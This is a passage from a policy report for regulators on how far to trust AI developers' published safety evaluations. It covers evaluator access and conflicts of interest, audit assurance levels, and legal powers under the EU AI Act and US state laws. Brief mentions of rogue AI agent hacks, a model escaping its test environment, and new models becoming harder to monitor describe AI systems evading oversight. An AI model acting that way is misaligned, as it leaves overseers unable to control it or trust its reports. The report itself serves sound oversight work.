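Evaluators wrote AEF-1, and METR, in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), and SecureBio both say they took part. Evaluators benefit if developers have to give them more time, so an official needn't treat 20 days as a scientific finding. But four days is so far below 20 that the exact figure hardly matters. Astra was not an exception. SecureBio (2026) had access to an earlier model, GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April, which included only six weekdays. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock,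 Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

With so little time, evaluators mostly run tests they have already built. They can't design new ones around what the model turns out to be good at, or tell whether a failure came from the model or from a bug in their own tools. Like weak elicitation generally, this undermines reassuring results much more than alarming ones. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer access can also correct false alarms, so a surprising alarm is still worth checking.

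Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that complains or refuses bad terms may not be invited back.

### Who pays, and who may publish

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announces that the consulting firm Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. They are to attack the models, assess their alignment, test safeguards and check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, though it said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house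 AI safety evaluation*.

Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed this as a possible conflict. In its announcement, Anthropic presented Accenture's work with business customers as an advantage, because Accenture knows how companies use AI. That may be true, but a damaging finding about Claude could hurt Accenture's sales.

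On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that to be "meaningfully independent", embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with AI developers and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition. Officials should treat its results like the developer's own, giving reassuring findings little extra weight and taking unwelcome ones seriously. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the arrangement isn't exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. This makes Accenture less dependent on any one developer, but no less dependent on the industry as a whole.

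METR joined on different terms on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received Anthropic laptops, office space and access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, and that they can publish without prior approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic may require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. If METR thinks a cut is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the six evaluators' work.

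Other evaluators have weaker rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with only METR in the highest so far. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without approval, but those in the lowest, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission. SecureBio states in its principles that developers have no authority to redact its results to hide unfavourable findings, and that it publishes its own reports where disclosure is appropriate. It is unclear how these principles apply when SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish. An official who reads a SecureBio report on a Claude model should ask which terms applied.

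A developer's veto over publication does the most harm when there are several evaluators. If officials know that a single evaluator tested the model once, a reassuring report is as informative as it would be without the veto. But if three evaluators each ran an independent test and the developer allowed only one reassuring report to appear, the chance of danger in the earlier example would be 4.2% instead of 2.0%, because the developer could choose among three results. An agency can deal with this by asking for the name of every evaluator that had access to the model.

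Evaluators also learn from talking with a developer's staff, which may carry risks for those employees. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account and said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, officials should ask whether employees may speak to an evaluator without a manager's permission.

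### METR's ties

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. Its money comes from donations, and it reported in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. It still has ties to the companies it assesses. Several of its staff used to work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR said it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff and that some people directly involved in the evaluation have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. It also wrote that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

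David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has questioned METR's independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff. The criticism has some merit, but METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on acceleration when agreement would have been easier. A single disagreement can't rule out subtler influence, such as a gentler tone or a reluctance to pursue some questions. METR's most troublesome tie is probably its need for future access, because even a well-funded evaluator can't test an unreleased model without the developer's consent.

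METR's disclosure makes it easier to allow for these effects. Officials should worry more about an evaluator that lists no ties at all, because in such a small field it probably hasn't looked for them.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

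Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group continued under the old system. In the other, the researchers changed several things at once:

- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool;
- a separate team went back and repeated a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

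Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true share was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The same auditors were more accurate at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants under the new rules cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

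The experiment shows that auditors' incentives can greatly affect what they report. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the plants in the second group got all the changes together. Either random assignment or the repeated measurements may have had little effect without the other.

The effect would probably be smaller in AI. Gujarat's auditors were apparently falsifying readings on a large scale, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this. The pressures on AI evaluators more often affect which tests they run, how long they have and how they word their findings, and a fixed fee would not necessarily change any of these. In Gujarat, a second team could also easily measure the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Repeating an AI evaluation costs much more, and two honest teams may get different scores.

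Random assignment would be the hardest part to copy. It requires many auditors who can do the same job, but perhaps only two or three organisations could test whether a model can help someone work with pathogens. The law also required audits of the Gujarat plants, whereas most AI developers can still refuse, so even a centrally funded evaluator would depend on the developer for access.

Two of the changes should transfer much better. An agency or an industry fund could pay evaluators at a set rate, so that a harsh report doesn't lose them a client. Anthropic has said that long-term funding should be pooled or governmental, which suggests that developers might accept this. A second team could also recheck a few results that the agency picks at random. Evaluators would know that someone might repeat their work, and the agency wouldn't have to pay for every test twice.

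Some proposals go further and call for permanent institutions. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends modeling them on Germany's TÜV associations, which inspect machinery and vehicles.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes deep outside access to companies' non-public information and defines four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust from the company.

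| Level | Time and access | Problems it can find | Problems it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of a model and see a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
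| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Auditors get partial access to model internals, samples of logs and interviews with staff | Careless practice and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample, and undisclosed models | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years. Auditors get full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
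| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several separate teams inspect sites without warning and verify the hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates. When *Frontier AI Auditing* came out in January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level that existing practice had reached. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It suggests AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Many of its contributors work for evaluation organisations, which would gain business from the proposal.

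Officials can use the scale to choose an audit that fits their concern. If they worry about a simple mistake in a published capability score, AAL-1 may be enough. If they worry about selective publication, they need at least AAL-2, because auditors at that level reproduce a sample of the company's own evaluations and read its logs. If they suspect the developer of lying, only the top two levels are much use. SecureBio had four days with Astra, less than even the few weeks usual at AAL-1. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 and in some ways goes beyond it, but Anthropic can still keep details of model architecture out of METR's reports.

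The levels apply to the company as a whole because an audit can be right about one model and still mislead. A developer might give auditors its best-behaved product while its staff use a more capable internal version with fewer safeguards. It might also change a filter a week after the audit. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a finding should apply only to the version, settings and uses that the evaluator examined, not to a developer or a family of models in general.

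The Frontier Model Forum gives developers more control over outside assessments. In its account, these assessments complement a company's internal process "where appropriate", and developers choose the timing and depth they consider most likely to produce useful results and give assessors only the minimum information necessary. The Forum's reasons are that developers know their models best, assessors vary in quality, and a badly timed test of an unfinished model can waste everyone's effort.

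*Frontier AI Auditing* would instead let auditors choose their methods and adjust the scope as problems appear. The disagreement matters to regulators because a developer that decides when to invite an evaluator and what to show it can shape the evidence almost as much as it can shape its own system card. This may be acceptable for low-risk questions. Before giving much weight to an outside result that clears a potentially dangerous model, an official should check whether the evaluator could have examined something the developer did not offer.

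### Testing by governments

Public bodies avoid some of these problems because developers don't pay them. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world since November 2023. It tests some models before release, and as part of the government, it has access to national security expertise that private evaluators lack. But it isn't a regulator, and it relies on developers' cooperation. It had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was no better than a private evaluator might have got.

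Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Both bodies do their own testing. In 2025, CAISI found two unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Its staff combined them into an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A government test that leads to a repair like this is persuasive because both sides had to agree that the problem was real.

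The American institute has also relied on private companies. Under an agreement announced by Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to developers, the government would help create tests, Scale would run them, and each developer would choose whether to share its results with the institute. This saved the government from building its own testing facilities but left developers free to withhold bad results. In June 2025 Meta, which builds its own models, bought 49% of Scale.

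Government evaluators have interests too. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reporting that agents built on one of them were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone can download the models. The finding may be accurate, but it suited a government that wanted other countries to buy American AI. A foreign regulator should ask for the method and repeat part of the test, as it would for a company's own evaluation.

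Joint testing by several governments can look more independent than it is. Adan and colleagues studied three exercises by the international network of AI institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any models. Its work extended the test to more languages and kinds of harm but did not provide a second measurement, so an official shouldn't count ten participating institutes as ten confirmations.

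The European Commission is in a stronger position, because the AI Act gives it power to evaluate general-purpose models itself.

### Few evaluators, most of them connected

Critics object that there are too few qualified evaluators and that most of them have ties to the laboratories. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that evaluators need expertise and that "that'll probably mean that their paths, their careers have crossed". Demand for evaluators will increase when Illinois begins requiring annual audits of the largest developers in 2028.

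Having few outside evaluators also reduces the variety of evidence. SecureBio tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and it belongs to a consortium that will build biological evaluations for the European Commission using existing tests such as SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. If a developer's published results and the Commission's evaluation both relied on that test, they could agree but share the same flaw.

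The shortage is a good reason to divide the work. Someone with close ties to a laboratory may be the best person to design a test of dangerous biology, and a statistician without those ties can check the scoring and sign the report. Repeating a documented test takes less specialised knowledge than inventing one, so universities and ordinary software auditors could do more of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends teams of subcontractors for this reason, along with cooling-off periods for people who move between a company and its auditor. Some governments already draw on older professions. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, requires financial institutions to have outside experts review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year.

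These measures won't produce enough evaluators quickly. Until there are more, an agency has to use the available evaluators on the claims that matter most, and an evaluator with ties to the developer that publishes its method and data will often be better than none. The agency should give those ties more weight when the evaluator judges whether a risk is acceptable than when it reports a score that others can recalculate.

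### Security

The other common objection is that access creates security risks. An evaluator given a version of the model without safeguards could leak or misuse it, and one that works for several companies could pass one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities a model assigns to its next words can reveal details of its design. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute that received support from Google for the work, has published a matrix of types of access and types of risk.

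These risks are real, but most depend on how evaluators get access. A developer can let evaluators query a model's internals through a controlled connection without handing over the weights. It can also issue temporary accounts, log what evaluators do and keep the most sensitive documents in a room on its premises. Charnock and colleagues think such measures, many of them routine in other industries, could probably contain the risks, though the measures take staff time that companies may not have. Newer methods would let each side keep its secrets from the other by running the test in protected hardware, but *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and the UK institute had tried this only on small systems not in commercial use.

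A developer that refuses evaluators access on security grounds should have to say which access is dangerous and why a safer form of it won't work. Financial auditors who can't obtain the records they need must say so, and may have to qualify their opinion or decline to give one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that AI auditors do much the same when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

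## Using legal powers to get more than was published

A developer that turns away an auditor may lose some credibility, but it usually breaks no law. Some regulators can now demand the information the auditor wanted, including material the developer chose not to publish, and seek a fine if the company withholds or falsifies it. The threat of a penalty can also make a developer's statement more believable, even if its wording doesn't change.

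### Why a penalty adds weight

Suppose a developer writes "We ran this test once, and the model passed" in a press release, then repeats it to a regulator that can fine it for false answers. A company that had run the test three times would take a bigger risk by lying to the regulator, so fewer such companies would do it. An official therefore has better grounds to believe the claim in a formal reply than in the press release.

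The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much more informative a formal reply is than a press release. The official thought that a published negative result was equally likely to come from a single run or the best of three, and put the chance of a dangerous capability at 8.3%. Suppose every developer that ran the test once says so. Of those that ran it three times, half would falsely claim a single run in a press release, but only one in ten would do so in a formal reply. The claim should then lower the official's estimate to 7.3% if it appears in a press release and to 5.9% if it appears in a formal reply.

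Even if the official were certain there had been only one run, the estimate would still be 5.3%, because the test misses one dangerous model in five. A penalty makes a company more careful about what it reports, but it can't improve a test with poor prompts. The official may learn more from the companies that admit to three runs, because the official can then ask what the other two showed.

Penalties also deter false statements only if somebody might discover the falsehood. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million under the EU's AI Act. If it thinks it has a 5% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most €30 million, and releasing a major model a month earlier could be worth more than that. Officials should give the most weight to answers they could check, such as a count of runs that also appears in the company's logs.

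An official can put a published result on this legal footing by asking the company precise questions about it. In a formal request about the TroubleshootingBench score in the Astra card, the official could ask how many attempts the score averages, which versions of the model took the test, and how often human reviewers overturned the grader. The official could also ask OpenAI to confirm that the published figure is still accurate or to correct it. The answers would deserve more weight than the card on facts the company can look up. They would add much less to a judgement such as "the remaining risk is acceptable", because it is hard to prove that a company didn't believe its own opinion.

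### Requests for information under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives the European Commission powers over companies that provide general-purpose models. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office, which began enforcement on 2 August 2026. Article 53 requires these companies to keep technical documentation. For the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires them to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

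The first power is to request information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answers. The company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for the answers.

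The word "incomplete" matters most for evaluation results. A developer that publishes one favourable run out of three may not have lied, but if the Commission asks for every run and the developer supplies only that one, it has broken the law.

The Commission announced on 1 September 2026 that it had sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Sources disagree on when it sent them. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August.

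Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. In the safety questions, the Commission asked what access the companies had given to outside evaluators and what they had done about the evaluators' recommendations, according to press reports summarised in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). It also enclosed guidance on carrying out external evaluations. The questions were well chosen, because published reports have tended to disclose least about access and about how evaluators were chosen.

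Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation, including adversarial testing, but doesn't explicitly require outsiders to do it. The commitment to use independent evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which is voluntary and allows exceptions. A company that refused outside testing might therefore have a defence, although Virkkunen told reporters that using external experts to test very capable models is an obligation under the Act (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

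### From voluntary briefings to formal questions

The Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic show how officials can move from relying on voluntary disclosure to using legal powers. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reports that an AI Office official said in March 2026, before the enforcement powers applied, that larger providers had been hesitant to share information. In late July, both companies told the Commission about hacking incidents involving their models before disclosing the incidents publicly. Officials said then that they might follow up "more formally", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

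Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that the AI Office sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had published a similar finding about Astra two months earlier, so an admission in a system card can be a starting point for official questions.

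Even a truthful answer can be incomplete if the company doesn't know the facts. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that many experts think it doesn't, because the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official argued that the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, an official can use Article 91 to ask about the tests behind a released model but may have no right to ask about a model still in development.

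Before relying on a company's answer to an information request, officials should also check which rule applied. The first requests were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply, according to Mondaq. Article 91, which covers models, states that the provider "shall supply the information requested".

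### The Commission's own tests

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also use this power to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, the Commission can demand access to a model's weights and source code, and to everything the developer's own employees can use. The developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This protection matters because a developer that saw the test questions could train its next model on them.

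These are much better terms than the four working days that SecureBio had with Astra. The regulation also deals with some of the conflicts of interest that affect private evaluators. When it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, but experts must declare their interests. Developers can object to an expert but can't choose one.

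The Commission's practical capacity is much weaker than its legal powers. In September it was still building secure environments for testing advanced models, so that it wouldn't have to rely only on companies' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Earlier in the year, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety, according to the title of Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An office of this size can check a few important claims but can't retest every model.

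### Corrective measures and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has confirmed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer offers during talks to take particular safety measures, the Commission can make that offer binding. For example, the Commission could accept a system card's promise to retest biology safeguards every month as a commitment, and the developer would then risk a fine if it missed a test.

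If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it finishes an investigation, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. It can also reopen a closed case if the decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. An official who closes a case because of a reassuring test result should therefore record exactly which answers the decision relied on.

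The Commission can fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, if they intentionally or negligently break their obligations, ignore or mislead the Commission when it requests information, refuse access to a model or disregard a corrective measure. It must first notify the developer of its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days to respond. According to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine.

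The same regulation limits how far a developer can rely on trade secrecy. The Commission can require the developer to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a public version and briefly describe every redaction. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the document as containing no confidential information.

### What signing the Code of Practice proves

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet the Act's obligations. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers of advanced models have signed it. By signing, a company publicly promises to follow the chapters it signed, and it may then use its adherence to demonstrate compliance with the Act.

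Signing the Code doesn't prove a company has kept its promise. It also doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Under the Act, only companies that follow official European standards get that presumption. Nor does signing mean the AI Office has approved a model or checked any of its test results. A company can also sign only part of the Code, as xAI did in 2025 when it signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign at all that year.

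An official should not give a published score extra weight just because the developer has signed the Code of Practice. But signatories to its safety chapter must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report, which the office can compare with the public model card.

Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains that companies that don't sign the Code can comply in other ways, but may face more information requests and demands for access. This is a sensible use of the Code, because signatories have already described how they meet their duties and the AI Office has to ask the other companies.

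### California's SB 53

California relies more on publication than on inspection. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model evading control, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Health benchmarks and ordinary coding scores would usually fall outside the law.

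California's statute requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new or substantially modified model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. A system card can serve as this report. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The statute lets developers make many of the choices that determine a result.

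| What SB 53 requires of large developers | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Where the thresholds are |
| Summarise its risk assessments and their results | Which tests to run, how hard to push the model and how much detail to give |
| State how far outside evaluators were involved | Whether to involve any |
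| Follow its own framework | What the framework promises, and when to change it, if it publishes the reason within 30 days |
| Explain redactions as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years | What to redact in the first place |

SB 53 also bars developers of covered models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about their models' catastrophic risks or how they manage them. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they have followed their frameworks. Both bans apply beyond the required reports, so they can cover a blog post or an interview, but they exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

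Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these duties, by suing a large developer for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and it is trivial for the leading laboratories. A public lawsuit over a false safety claim would probably hurt them more than the penalty.

The ban should increase an official's confidence in concrete statements, such as whether a developer ran a test or followed a stated procedure. It helps much less with wording like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", because a company in that position could argue that publishing its central estimate was reasonable. The Attorney General would need to obtain the private estimate and its range to find out whether the public wording was misleading. SB 53 makes this easier by requiring developers to keep unredacted versions, but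 it gives the state no power to test the model like the one in Article 92.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, but the state amended it to follow California's approach. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and will be liable for false statements about them. They will have to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

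The specialist office may matter more than the higher penalties, because staff who read system cards every week are more likely to notice that a developer has stopped reporting a test than California's Attorney General, who enforces laws on every subject.

Illinois has adopted a similar disclosure framework and will require annual audits of the largest developers from 2028. This addresses a gap in California's framework, under which a company can truthfully report that no outsider checked its results. The audits will be most useful if auditors can examine unpublished runs. Until the audits begin, officials in all three states will mostly depend on developers' own accounts.

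In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An agency whose powers come from a state law should keep copies of the evidence it has gathered, in case a court suspends that law.

### The federal position

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to evaluate advanced models or let outsiders test them. The promises that company leaders signed in September 2026, including one to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, carry no penalty if broken. A regulator should treat them as evidence of what the companies intended, and ask which auditor each company has hired.

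The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025, would go further by creating a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part before deploying them, and would face penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

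Federal officials don't need a new statute to put a developer at legal risk for false claims. Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to the federal government about a matter within its jurisdiction is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, even if the government couldn't have compelled the statement. CAISI, the government's testing centre, can't compel a developer to answer, but it can ask the company to repeat a published claim in a signed letter. An honest company loses almost nothing by signing, so officials should ask why if a company refuses.

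### Consumer-protection law

General laws against deception can also apply to false evaluation claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Companies must have a reasonable basis for objective claims before making them, and if they advertise that tests prove a claim, they must have tests that prove it.

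In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, because the developer had trained the tool mainly on academic writing. Workado agreed to an order that bars it from making such claims without reliable evidence.

Texas reached a settlement in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's Attorney General alleged that this was probably inaccurate, and the company denied wrongdoing. Under the settlement, Pieces must either explain what any such measure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor to support its claims. A regulator could ask the same of any developer that advertises an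 evaluation score.

Consumer law has a significant gap, however, because a false result from a biology evaluation could endanger the public without misleading any customer about the purchase. A hospital buying software cares about its error rate, but a person paying for a chatbot may not care whether it could help someone make a weapon.

### Securities law

Investors care about a wider range of risks, because a catastrophe or a ban could destroy a company's value. US securities fraud rules cover materially false statements and half-truths made in connection with the sale of shares. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main rule against misleading statements. A company may therefore be safe under that rule if it publishes nothing about a failed test, but it could be liable if it publishes only the successful run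 and the omission makes its statement misleading.

The rules are stricter for a registration statement, which a company files before it sells shares to the public. Once the statement takes effect, investors can sue the company over a material error without proving that it meant to deceive. The usual legal protection for companies' forecasts doesn't apply to a first public offering.

These rules apply to Anthropic's filing of 10 November, which went further on AI-accelerated research than the system card of the day before. Liability may have encouraged the fuller statement, but so may METR's criticism, which had appeared the previous week. When two documents differ in wording, officials should start with the one that exposes the company to greater liability.

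Opinions are harder to challenge than factual claims. In Omnicare (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. The same test would suit a developer's verdict that a risk is low, so an official should ask what evidence the company had against that verdict.

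### Do penalties make developers publish less?

Developers might respond to liability by publishing less detail. A company that could be punished for a precise false number may prefer to write that its model "performed well in extensive testing". Courts often dismiss lawsuits over phrases this vague, because no reasonable investor would rely on them. If penalties apply only to what developers choose to publish, their lawyers will advise leaving out the details that regulators most need.

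Research on financial disclosure gives this objection some support. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that technology and pharmaceutical companies published more forecasts after Congress reduced companies' liability for them in 1995. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found in 2009 that companies tended to disclose less after shareholders had sued them over earlier disclosures. Forecasts are more uncertain than test scores, so the effect on evaluation results might be smaller, but there is little reason to think it would disappear.

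A developer with a duty to disclose can't choose to stay silent. Under SB 53, a large developer can't avoid liability by publishing no results, and under Article 91 it can't omit a run that the Commission has asked about. But the duty has to be specific, because a company can satisfy a general duty with a general answer. A regulator that wants the number of runs, the model version and the grader's error rate should ask for each one explicitly.

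A duty to disclose results also needs enforcement. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register within a year of the trial ending. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that only 41% of 4,209 trials had met the deadline, and that the government had never fined anyone for missing it.

Protecting developers who make honest mistakes can reduce the remaining pressure to be vague. Since the 1970s, US pilots have been able to report their own errors in confidence to a system that NASA runs. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. AI regulators could copy this by waiving penalties when a developer promptly corrects a published result before anyone else finds the error. Such a rule would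 protect OpenAI, which replaced Astra's faulty health scores 19 days after publishing them.

SB 53's good-faith exemption already works partly this way, but a developer could abuse it by avoiding tests that might contradict its claims. A better rule would protect developers that kept records of how they reached a figure and disclosed what they hadn't tested. Such a developer could publish an uncertain estimate with its range at little legal risk, while one that published a confident number without records would have to defend it.

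## Grading the result and making the decision

Once a developer has answered the regulator's questions or missed the deadline, an official has to decide how much weight to give the published result and what to do about the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that there is little consensus on how to interpret evaluation results or use them in decisions. The four grades described here therefore only illustrate how an agency could proceed; no agency follows them as a rule.

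### Four grades

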